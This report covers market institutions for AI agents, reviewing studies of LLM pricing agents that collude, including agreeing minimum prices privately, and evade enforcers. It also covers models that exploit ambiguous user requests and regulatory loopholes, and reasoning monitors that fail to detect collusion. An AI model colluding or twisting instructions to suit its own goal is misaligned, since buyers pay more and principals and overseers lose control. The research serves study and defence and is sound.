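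Holmström's informativeness principle offers a partial answer. Pay should depend on any extra evidence that reveals more about what the agent did. The breakdown rate of similar cars at other shops is such evidence, because it helps separate bad work from bad luck. If 20% of old vans with similar drivers break down whichever shop services them, a 20% breakdown rate for those vans at one shop is not unusual. An intermediary with thousands of customers could make that comparison, which no single driver can.

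Comparing suppliers fairly requires a lot of information about their customers. Comparisons can also discourage suppliers from helping one another, or encourage them to collude.

### Trusting the assessor

Mileage and driving habits are already sensitive, but the institute's planned test involving people's social lives would collect far more personal information. The assessor would record what makes people feel fulfilled, what they lack, their finances and who is close to them, then check in with them repeatedly. The institute expects software to eventually infer much of this without asking them.

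Whoever holds such information and controls the payments could also influence what people want. If event organisers earn money when guests report a meaningful evening, they will favour events that people describe as meaningful, and the assessor may steer people towards those events. A friendship that is difficult for a year but important afterwards might score badly. Edelman and colleagues describe a related danger, "value collapse", in which AI assistants narrow people's rich set of aims to a few that are easy to optimise. They list as an open question how to tell real help with one's values from subtle manipulation.

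The institute replies that intermediaries would be audited non-profits with transparent assessment methods, and that several would compete in each market. They would exist only to measure outcomes and route payments, unlike suppliers, which have products to sell.

These safeguards would help, but they conflict with other parts of the plan. Competition lets dissatisfied users leave, but it also divides users among intermediaries, and one with 1,000 users has less bargaining power than one with 10,000. Auditors can confirm that payments followed the scores more easily than they can confirm that a high score means a better life. Non-profit status removes shareholders who might want to sell the data or favour a supplier, but the institute's Oliver Klingefjord has said it was planning a for-profit spin-off, structured to resist bad incentives. Edelman said on the Jim Rutt Show that concentrated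 power is the risk his team thinks about most, and he was unsure whether its planned defences would work.

### The pilot with 200 people

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to test the idea on social life. Its $185,000 funding request, *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, describes trials with groups of 12 to 20 people, followed by one with 200 people in which an AI would allocate $20,000. In *Market Intermediaries*, the institute announced the larger trial for summer 2025.

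*LLM Market Intermediaries*, an undated funding proposal, describes the test in more detail and schedules it for the autumn. An AI would interview each participant about their unmet social needs and spend $100 on events and activities for them. Organisers would receive money only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience. The researchers would compare the results with those of a control group.

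The design is flawed because the control group would spend its own money. People who receive a free evening out may be happier than people who pay for one, however well the AI chooses. Giving both groups $100 would be a fairer test.

In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute was looking for testers for a social app that suggests activities for friends. It planned to add the contracting system only after the app worked well. According to an update on the funding page, the project is funded and "well underway", and early results will follow. The institute does not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the test with 200 people took place.

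Good results from such a test would not show whether the design can withstand gaming. The institute's funding request warns that 200 participants would not include the bad actors and "system-gamers" who might defeat the design at a larger scale.

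## Written prohibitions and enforced sanctions in markets of AI agents

A market intermediary can get its users good terms only if suppliers compete for their business. But suppliers would earn more by colluding, which means coordinating to keep prices above, or output below, the competitive level. A ban on collusion is a good test of whether a social rule can bind agents that seek profit, because the sellers all gain from breaking it at the buyers' expense.

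### How sellers can collude without an agreement

Suppose two firms sell computing hours in the marketplace. Each hour costs 6 credits to supply, and the price per hour, in credits, is 30 minus the total number of hours on offer. Each firm chooses only how many hours to offer. Economists call this a Cournot duopoly, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838.

| | Hours offered (A, B) | Price | Profit (A, B) |
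|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 8, 8 | 14 | 64, 64 |
| Both hold back | 6, 6 | 18 | 72, 72 |
| A breaks ranks | 9, 6 | 15 | 81, 54 |

If the firms meet only once, each offers 8 hours, because neither can gain by changing its own quantity alone. Both would earn more if each offered fewer hours, but each would then be tempted to offer 9.

Repetition changes this. Suppose each firm holds back for as long as the other does, and returns to 8 hours for good once the other breaks ranks. Breaking ranks then gains a firm 9 credits now and costs it 8 in every later round. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a credit in the next round is worth today. Holding back pays if

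$$9 \le 8(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac{9}{17} \approx 0.53.$$

The threshold is 9/17 in any Cournot duopoly with straight-line demand and equal, constant costs. Agents that trade every minute easily pass it, since a minute's delay hardly reduces the value of a credit. They don't have to exchange messages, but they must settle on the same plan when many others are also stable.

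If an enforcer has probability *p* of catching a firm that holds back in a given round, and fines it *S*, the expected penalty *pS* raises the threshold to (9 + *pS*)/17. An expected penalty of 4 credits raises it to 0.76. At 8 credits it reaches 1, and even the most patient firm does better by competing. If the enforcer catches only a tenth of cases, an expected penalty of 8 credits requires a fine of 80 credits, which is more than a firm's whole profit for the round.

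A written ban has no effect in this model unless it changes *p* or *S*. But AI agents also follow instructions, so a ban might affect their behavior even if it changes neither.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues let simple trial-and-error programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts. Some economists reply that such programs may end up with high prices only because they stop experimenting too soon. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

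Language models can charge above the competitive price without being trained in the particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged well above the competitive price, and in some games more than a monopolist would. They charged less if their instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Garra (2026) recounts in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that Fish et al. also rewound finished games, replaced an agent's notes with concerns about a price war, and got higher prices. This is fairly good evidence that reasoning about retaliation contributed to the high prices.

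Newer models also collude. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents sold the same goods. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, since identical sellers would also charge the same price under perfect competition, but the explicit agreements on minimum prices are much stronger evidence.

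How much agents collude depends on the model. Lee put cheap models from four providers in markets of four firms, in every even mixture. All-Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price, while Claude and DeepSeek undercut it by a few cents and earned more. A law that punished whichever firm first raised its price could therefore miss the firms that profited most.

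Prices also depend on how a firm sets up its agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they read the full history of rivals' prices and posted a new price every round, even in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another.

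### A written ban and a schedule of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with enforced penalties. In its version of the Cournot game, two firms each make two products. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. The easiest way to collude is to divide the market, with each firm making only the product that costs it less. In an earlier version of the game, by Lin and colleagues, language models did this without being told to collude.

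The researchers ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other, which gave six configurations. Each of the three regimes had 90 runs in total. In the first regime, the agents had no rules and maximised profit. In the second, their instructions contained a prompt constitution, a fixed list of rules with no penalty for breaking them. The rules prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and the list included a warning that someone might be monitoring the agents.

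The third regime used a governance graph, a public machine-readable list of permitted states, violations, sanctions and ways to return to good standing. An ordinary program called the Oracle reads each round's quantities and market shares. It checks for firms that change their output in step or keep it suspiciously similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that concentrate on one product. When these signals cross fixed thresholds, the Oracle opens a case.

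Another program, the Controller, checks which sanctions the graph allows for a firm with that status and applies one. A firm first gets a warning. If the pattern continues, it loses 35% of its profit for the round, and later 75% or 100%. The last resort is suspension, which forces the firm's production to zero for a few rounds. The Controller records every step in an append-only log so that others can check its decisions.

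Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two rounds in which the market looks competitive again, which it can spend to lower its fine by one level. Every round, each agent receives its current status and advice on how to recover. In one game, a firm running on GPT-5 Mini was told in round 25 that its penalty rate was 100%, that it had paid $3,028.20 so far, and that it needed two clean rounds before it could lower its fine.

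Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same condition for deterrence as the example above, that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. Their fines look large enough to meet it. If prices start at $100 and fall in a straight line as output grows, as in Lin and colleagues' version, dividing the market raises each firm's profit by about a quarter. That gain is a fifth of a colluding firm's profit, so the expected penalty from a 35% fine exceeds it if colluding firms are fined a little more than half the time.

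### What the fines achieved

The study scores each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceed their levels in the competitive outcome.

| Models running the two firms | No rule | Prompt constitution | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
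| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The governance graph lowered the score in all six configurations, reducing the average from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion, which was severe in 44.4% of runs. The ban seems to have helped when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Mixing models from different companies made little difference under any regime.

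The Controller seems to have had to police the market constantly because the threat of penalties alone was not enough. It took action against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 governed runs, and across all the runs it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Nearly a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

There are two reasons to be careful with the result. First, the Oracle fines firms for specialisation and concentration, and the score measures the same two things, so agents could improve their scores without lowering prices much. Total profits fell by about 16%, but the fines came out of those profits. Second, the governed agents, unlike the others, received a notice every round about their own status, often with advice to diversify across products. Testing a regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the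 fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list other limits. The market had only two firms, which could not sign contracts or communicate, and no competitor could enter. The thresholds were fixed, so agents might learn to stay just below them. The models were small ones from 2025, and stronger models may follow a written ban better.

### Other tests of warnings and fines

Garra found a warning more effective. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A written warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. A penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge reduced it to 8%, although the agents' only information about the penalty was the fall in their profits. Each condition had only seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

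Two other changes had even larger effects. Adding a third seller with random prices near the competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the competitive benchmark, and replacing the agents' ordinary instructions with the version that mentions the benefits of undercutting did the same. Where new sellers are available, an authority might therefore do more by encouraging them than by fining the existing ones.

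*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a less successful test of fines. A language model acted as a "Warden" and fined two agents running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Their extra profit barely changed, probably because the fines were too small. Collusion accounted for about 18% of the agents' profit, while the fines took only a few percent.

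Telling the small agents to avoid collusion backfired. Their average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, against a competitive price of $1.47, and they also earned less. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so written bans help with some models. But the firm that profits from collusion usually writes the prompt and has little reason to include a ban.

Most of these experiments intervene while prices are still settling. A real enforcer will often arrive later, when the agents have a long history of high prices to refer to. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies that case by saving a market's history after collusion has formed and resuming the market from that point under different conditions.

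### Changing costs without changing goals

The case for sanctions rests on the earlier point that institutions can change the consequences of misconduct without changing what agents want. *Alignment as Institutional Design* applies this idea to competing parts inside one AI system and predicts that good design will make misalignment "costly, detectable, and correctable" but never eliminate it. Applying the idea to markets assumes that the agents want something the enforcer can take away.

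*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where that assumption failed. The town's ten Grok agents could work, vote, steal from one another and commit violence. An agent could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender lost "Influence", which determined its pay. One agent, Anchor, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". It committed 86% of the crimes in the main test of sanctions and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Offenders typically committed their next crime within an hour of game time.

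Anchor, one of the ten agents, treated a penalty only as more conflict. Sanctions may have worked better on the other nine, which committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record proved almost every report. But the agents also knew which system was in force, and that knowledge may explain the difference.

Agents could also still expect to gain from crime. An agent gained 80 points of Influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if someone reported and proved it. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, the expected penalty was about 69 points even with nearly certain proof. A reporting rate of about 38% would have cancelled the expected gain. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against sanctions than it first appears, and it did not involve a market. Two of the researchers also designed the record-keeping system they tested.

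Blocking forbidden actions outright worked much better, and no crimes occurred in those runs. A marketplace could block theft the same way, but collusion is harder to block because each high price or low quantity is permitted and only the pattern is harmful. A price cap comes closest, but someone would have to choose its level.

### What an enforcer can observe

The victims of collusion often do not know about it. A buyer who pays 18 credits for a computing hour cannot tell that competition would have set the price at 14. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could calculate the competitive outcome because they had specified the demand and the costs. A real marketplace would have to estimate both, and the firms would have an incentive to exaggerate their costs.

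Reading agents' written reasoning is an unreliable way to detect collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports an experiment that adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. The agents' extra profit ranged from almost nothing to 78% of the maximum, but another model that read their reasoning put the probability of collusion between 32% and 34% throughout. Seven models acting as judges did no better.

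The paper therefore proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they may make market decisions, using test markets that are kept secret and changed often. This would catch agents that collude in any market resembling the test. But Bichler and colleagues found that the same models behave differently depending on what data they receive and how often they act, so a certificate for passing the test would have to cover the agent's whole setup and lapse when the firm changed it.

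Agents also adapt to what the enforcer counts. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' runs, each type of crime had a small allowance, and agents that had used up their allowance for intimidation switched to punching. In a market, a suspended firm could return with a new agent under another name unless the marketplace checked identities. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests penalties that escalate with repeated or better-proven violations, but these also depend on the enforcer recognizing repeat offenders.

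### Deciding what counts as harm

The two-product game shows how hard it is to define collusion by its results. Suppose again that prices start at $100 and fall in a straight line as more is sold. When both firms make both products and don't collude, each product sells for about $63. If they divide the market and each acts as a monopolist, the price is $70. But if they competed on price, then for each product the firm with costs of $40 would charge just under $50 and take every customer. The market would be just as divided as under collusion, but buyers would pay about $20 less.

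A detector that uses only data on which firm makes which product would lead to fines in both cases. The notices' advice to diversify would also lead each firm to make more of the product it makes less efficiently. Adding prices to the evidence would help, provided the enforcer knew the firms' costs.

Another approach is to look at how firms respond to one another. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests whether agents punish those that defect, on the view that this enforcement defines collusion. An investigator could make one agent cut its price and watch how the rest respond. Ordinary competitors also match price cuts, so the sign of collusion would be a temporary punishment followed by a return to high prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) quotes the economist Mallesh Pai on why regulators want such evidence. He thinks they can hardly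 intervene just because "these prices feel wrong", without a threat or an agreement to point to.

### What competition law forbids

Competition law mostly punishes agreements and lets sellers charge high prices they set independently. The usual justification is that people rarely manage to collude without talking to each other. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that this justification doesn't hold for AI agents, because they can easily collude without talking to each other and without leaving evidence such as emails.

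*AI and collusion* (2026) explains how the UK's Competition and Markets Authority interprets competition law. Rivals clearly break the law if they agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. They can also break it by passing confidential information through a shared pricing provider. When separate algorithms merely react to one another in predictable ways, the main prohibition applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice". Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 10% of annual turnover.

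The CMA can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination there without proving that the firms reached an understanding, which is closer to the governance graph's approach. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, which helps because victims seldom know enough to complain.

Recent US state laws have focused on shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in 2025, covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes cases easier to bring without direct evidence of a conspiracy. A New York law passed the same year bars residential landlords from setting rents through software that coordinates rents among them.

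The leading American cases make a similar distinction. The Justice Department accused the software company RealPage of using landlords' private data to recommend rents to competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. A few months earlier, a federal appeals court had rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs in that case had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

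Under European Union law, courts can treat a company's silence as participation in collusion. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had colluded, unless they distanced themselves from it. An AI agent that reads such a message and keeps trading could put its principal in the same position.

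These rules all target agreements, common systems or shared private information. They do not clearly cover two firms that buy different models, share nothing except public prices and still end up charging too much. The firms in the Cournot experiment were in that position, and the governance graph fined them anyway. A marketplace could do the same by making acceptance of such fines a condition of joining. Its operator would then have to decide which prices and market shares are unacceptable, a judgment competition law usually avoids by basing liability on whether the firms agreed.

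## Turning legal rules into executable code

A program could fine colluding firms in the Cournot experiment because its designers had reduced collusion to numerical thresholds. Many laws already contain a number, so they look ready for the same treatment. A speed limit is about as simple as a law gets, and in 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how well it survives translation into code, in a paper called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

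### One drive, 52 programs

Researchers recorded a Toyota Prius's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the readings and the route's speed limits to 52 programmers. Each worked alone on a program to issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks to complete the task. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

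Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that this single drive produced anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), the researchers put the possible total at over 500 tickets, on a route that has at most two police cars on a given day.

To see where such a spread comes from, suppose the speed limit is 55 miles an hour and eight successive readings are 54, 56, 57, 54, 56, 61, 62 and 54.

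| What counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 5 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Each trip with any speeding | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

The law doesn't answer this question because officers never needed it to. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading, and most officers ignore the first few miles an hour over the limit. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the speed limit even with the cruise control set to that limit, so some tolerance seems fair.

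When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all of them said no except one, who would agree if given a secret exemption (Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013)).

A traffic authority would presumably do better than these students, who had no legal training. The researchers recommended careful specifications and thorough testing. But whoever writes the specification must still choose a row of the table, and that choice determines whether a driver keeps a clean record or loses their licence.

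### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "55 miles an hour", defines in advance what people may do. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves much of that for a judge to decide afterwards. Under the rule, a driver doing 56 on an empty road can be punished, while one doing 54 in thick fog cannot. A judge applying the standard can treat both drivers sensibly, but drivers cannot be sure in advance what it requires, and judges will disagree.

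The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules are more expensive to write and standards more expensive to apply, so rules suit situations that come up often. Suppose a detailed rule on urgent computing jobs costs the marketplace 1,000 credits to write and almost nothing to apply, while a standard costs 100 credits to write and 3 each time somebody judges a job. The rule becomes cheaper after 300 jobs, which busy agents might reach in minutes.

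Rules also suit ordinary code because a program can use only the inputs its designers gave it, so they must decide in advance which circumstances will count. Hartzog and colleagues use the example of a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital. American law often excuses an offence that prevents a greater harm. A programmer could add an exception for hospital trips, but could not list every other emergency that might excuse speeding.

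Some programming languages can represent vagueness up to a point. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) encodes the rules for allocating school places, including the parts that leave officials some discretion. Where the law allows more than one result, the program produces each possible conclusion with its justification in ordinary language, but a person still has to judge between them.

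Language models can make a standard cheaper to apply. If it costs a hundredth of a credit to have a model judge whether a job is urgent, the rule becomes cheaper than the standard only after 90,000 jobs. The marketplace would then get the flexibility of a standard at nearly the cost of a rule, but also the unpredictability of a standard.

### Statutes as programs

People have been writing statutes as programs for forty years. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) traces the idea to Marek Sergot and colleagues, who in 1986 encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language built for logical reasoning. Language models now do some of the translation. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), they write code that separately determines whether a regulation applies, whether someone complied with it, and what legal effect follows. For the marketplace's medical reserve, the code would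 check whether a job came from a registered hospital and whether the operator had kept hours free for it, then determine what the hospital is owed if the operator had not.

It is hard to know whether a program implements a law correctly. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language designed for law, reports showing code to lawyers after a two-hour course. Seven of the lawyers were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of those seven spotted a planted bug. The paper describes this result as very encouraging, which is reasonable after two hours of training, but it is less encouraging for anyone who intends to rely on a lawyer's certification.

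Korean law gives small and medium-sized firms tax and other benefits. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program to decide which firms qualified in a given year and compared its answers with 10,901 statements that listed companies had made in their annual reports.

When Korea changed its size tests in 2015, a transitional clause outside the main text of the law let firms that had qualified under the old tests keep their status until March 2018. Adding that clause to the program raised its agreement with the companies' statements from 83–86% to 89–90%.

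It was also unclear whether those firms could then claim a further three-year grace period. Bae thought they could not. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the annual statements, and 130 of those matched Bae's reading. This supports Bae's reading fairly well, though nearly a third of the statements contradicted it. The companies were describing themselves, so their statements are evidence of how they applied the law, which may differ from what it required.

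The usual way to grade such programs is to compare their answers with those of someone who has read the same law. Bae also had four language models write programs, and found signs that this method can overstate their accuracy, because a program that shares the grader's interpretation scores well even if that interpretation is wrong.

A German comparison in the same paper shows the limits of turning rules into code. Hospitals there may perform certain procedures only if they expect to do enough of them, and insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". A program can encode the threshold but not the insurers' judgment about a forecast. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that were still entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64%.

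### How a smart contract executes

The programs described so far only give an answer, which a person can ignore. A smart contract also moves the money. Suppose the advertising firm and the hospital put their emergency agreement on a blockchain:

1. A developer writes the terms as a program and publishes it on the blockchain, where it gets its own address. Nobody can then alter the code unless the developer included a way to do so.
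2. The hospital sends 50 credits to that address, and the program now controls them.
3. The program does nothing until someone sends it a signed request. When the firm has released its 20 hours, its agent asks for payment and pays a small fee to have the request processed.
4. The computers that maintain the blockchain all run the program on the same inputs. If any condition fails, they cancel the whole request, although the firm still loses the fee.
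5. If every condition holds, they record the firm's new balance. The hospital does not have to approve the payment and cannot stop it.

Because the program cannot observe a hospital or a computer, it relies on an oracle, an outside service that reports facts to the blockchain, to confirm that there was an emergency and that the hours arrived. If the oracle reports a staff drill as an emergency, the program pays for the drill, so the outcome of the parties' old disagreement about drills now depends on how someone configured the oracle.

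This is useful when neither side trusts the other to pay. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) describes a more ambitious principle, "code is law", under which the code prevails in any dispute because it is public and unambiguous. The paper's objection is that translating people's promises into code lets developers embed their own interpretation of them.

### The DAO

The best-known test of that principle was The DAO, a 2016 investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of people had put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Under the fund's published terms, its code took precedence over any description of it in words.

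When an investor withdrew their share, the program sent the money before setting the investor's balance to zero. But the recipient could itself be a program that responded to the payment by requesting another withdrawal before the first had finished. If the investor had 10 ether in the fund, the balance still showed 10 at that point, so the fund sent another 10 ether, and this could happen repeatedly. Setting the balance to zero before paying would have prevented it.

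On 17 June 2016 an attacker used this fault to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was a legitimate reward under the fund's terms. That argument is hard to refute if the code was the whole agreement, but hardly any investor could have thought they were agreeing to let someone take the fund's money this way.

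The code also held the withdrawn ether in a new fund for about four weeks before anyone could spend it, which gave people time to react. In July, after a bitter debate, most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and continued the old blockchain, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

So the users could appeal, but only by persuading most of the network to rewrite its records. That was possible because the theft was enormous and widely known. A student who lost 2 credits to a similar fault could not expect a network to rewrite its records for them.

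### What the law asks of smart contracts

Courts have not accepted that code replaces law. In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, concluded that existing contract law could deal with smart contracts. It suggested that judges interpret coded terms by asking what a reasonable person who understood the code would take them to mean.

A Singapore case shows how judges can decide what a party to an automatic trade knew. In 2017 a fault on the trading platform Quoine led its software to buy ether from another company's program, paying in bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract. To decide whether the other company had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what its programmer had known when writing the program. This test works for a program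 whose responses are fixed in advance, but it would be much harder to apply to an agent that runs on a language model and decides on its terms during the negotiation.

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. These contracts must include a way to stop or interrupt them safely, and must allow records to be kept after a shutdown. They must also resist errors and manipulation, control who can operate them, and match the terms of the underlying agreement.

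In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36, which requires developers to include an off switch, as part of a package to simplify digital law. Even if the article stays in force, it would cover a smart contract in the marketplace that sells access to a data set, but not one that sells computing hours.

### What a mandate can check

A mandate limits what an agent may do for its own principal, unlike a smart contract, which binds two parties to each other. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographic signatures to prove what a user authorised.

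If the user is present, the seller and the user both sign a description of the basket and its price. Any later change to the items or the total invalidates the signatures. If the user will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance. It can describe what they want in ordinary language and set conditions such as a price limit, a list of acceptable sellers or products, a requirement that the purchase be refundable, and an expiry time. A separate record tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. A rival protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the same month, uses a payment token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until a set time.

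Suppose the student signs a mandate for an agent to buy a data set.

| The student's wish | What software can check |
|---|---|
| Spend at most 8 credits | The total |
| Buy before Friday | The time of the purchase |
| Use one of these three sellers | The seller's identity |
| Only if I can return it | Whether the seller offers refunds, but not whether it will honour them |
| It should suit my thesis | Nothing directly; a person or a model has to judge |
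| Buy ethically | Nothing, until someone defines "ethically" |

The checks in the first three rows are strong because they do not depend on the agent. Even if a dishonest seller talks the agent into paying 20 credits, the payment system can reject the payment. But a limit of 8 credits per purchase still allows ten purchases of 8, unless the mandate also caps the total.

The student could say fairly quickly whether a data set suited the thesis, but "buy ethically" fails because people disagree about what it means. An ethical data set might be one whose subjects gave consent, one whose labellers earned a decent wage, or one that took little electricity to produce. The student could replace the wish with a list of certified sellers, which software could check perfectly, but the certifier would then decide what "ethical" means, and sellers would work on getting the certificate. A signature proves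 only that the student asked for an ethical purchase, which might help in a later dispute.

### Models that find the gaps

A gap between a rule's wording and its purpose matters more if agents look for it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and told them to comply with a user whose ambiguous request conflicted with that goal.

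In the first test, a model had to keep as many objects as it could, and the user asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked separately what the user wanted, all the larger models correctly interpreted "some" as more than one, but in the test they still acted on the reading that suited their goal.

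The second test used sentences such as "a job goes first if it is medical and urgent or prepaid". The advertising firm's prepaid job goes first if "medical and urgent" is grouped together, but waits if "urgent or prepaid" is. The researchers used tax laws and card-game rules with this structure, and swapped the payoffs to see whether a model would change its interpretation to match. Several did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often, though far from every time. The tax results are harder to interpret because many models treated lower tax payments as what the government would want.

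The third test used 36 short stories in which the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. People's willingness to exploit a loophole depends on who is asking, but the models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

The instructions strongly encouraged the behaviour, and some models, including several trained to reason at length, hardly exploited the ambiguities. But principals routinely give agents goals like these, and the models in the study are now old and weak.

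In a larger experiment that used real regulations, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems for *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. For each of 32 systems, they took a regulation whose loopholes the authorities had later closed and removed the fixes. The other 40 had planted loopholes, and half of those systems were set in fictional worlds.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. It received the text of the rules and a description of how outcomes would be scored, and it proposed strategies, which a second model simulated and scored. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Each time a strategy succeeded by exploiting one, they added a clause forbidding it and continued training.

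On average, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the fixes that authorities had made, meaning it found a strategy the fix would have blocked. About 91% of its strategies matched a real fix. Four other models, trained the same way, rediscovered between 46% and 52%.

Training contributed less to this result than the headline figure suggests. Without this training, the same model found 54% when it made the same number of attempts. On the planted loopholes, the trained model did no better than the best of the simpler methods. The historical loopholes were public knowledge, so descriptions of them may also have been in both versions' pretraining data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can find gaps in rules than that this training teaches them to do so.

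The defences did not work well. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by twenty delayed the discovery of the first loophole but hardly changed the total found, probably because a strategy that complies with the wording attracts few penalties. Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was to get a high score. When the trained model reviewed its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

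This is a problem for the marketplace even if no principal wants to cheat, because a firm that trains its agent on profit from real deals is running much the same experiment without researchers to study the results.

### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Liu and colleagues suggest that rule-makers use trained models to search draft regulations for loopholes, with human experts checking every supposed loophole. Their most encouraging example is American law on generic medicines. The fixes for the first loopholes the model found resembled a 2003 reform, the next ones resembled a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. If a search of the draft law had exposed even the first of these loopholes, patients might have had cheaper medicines years earlier.

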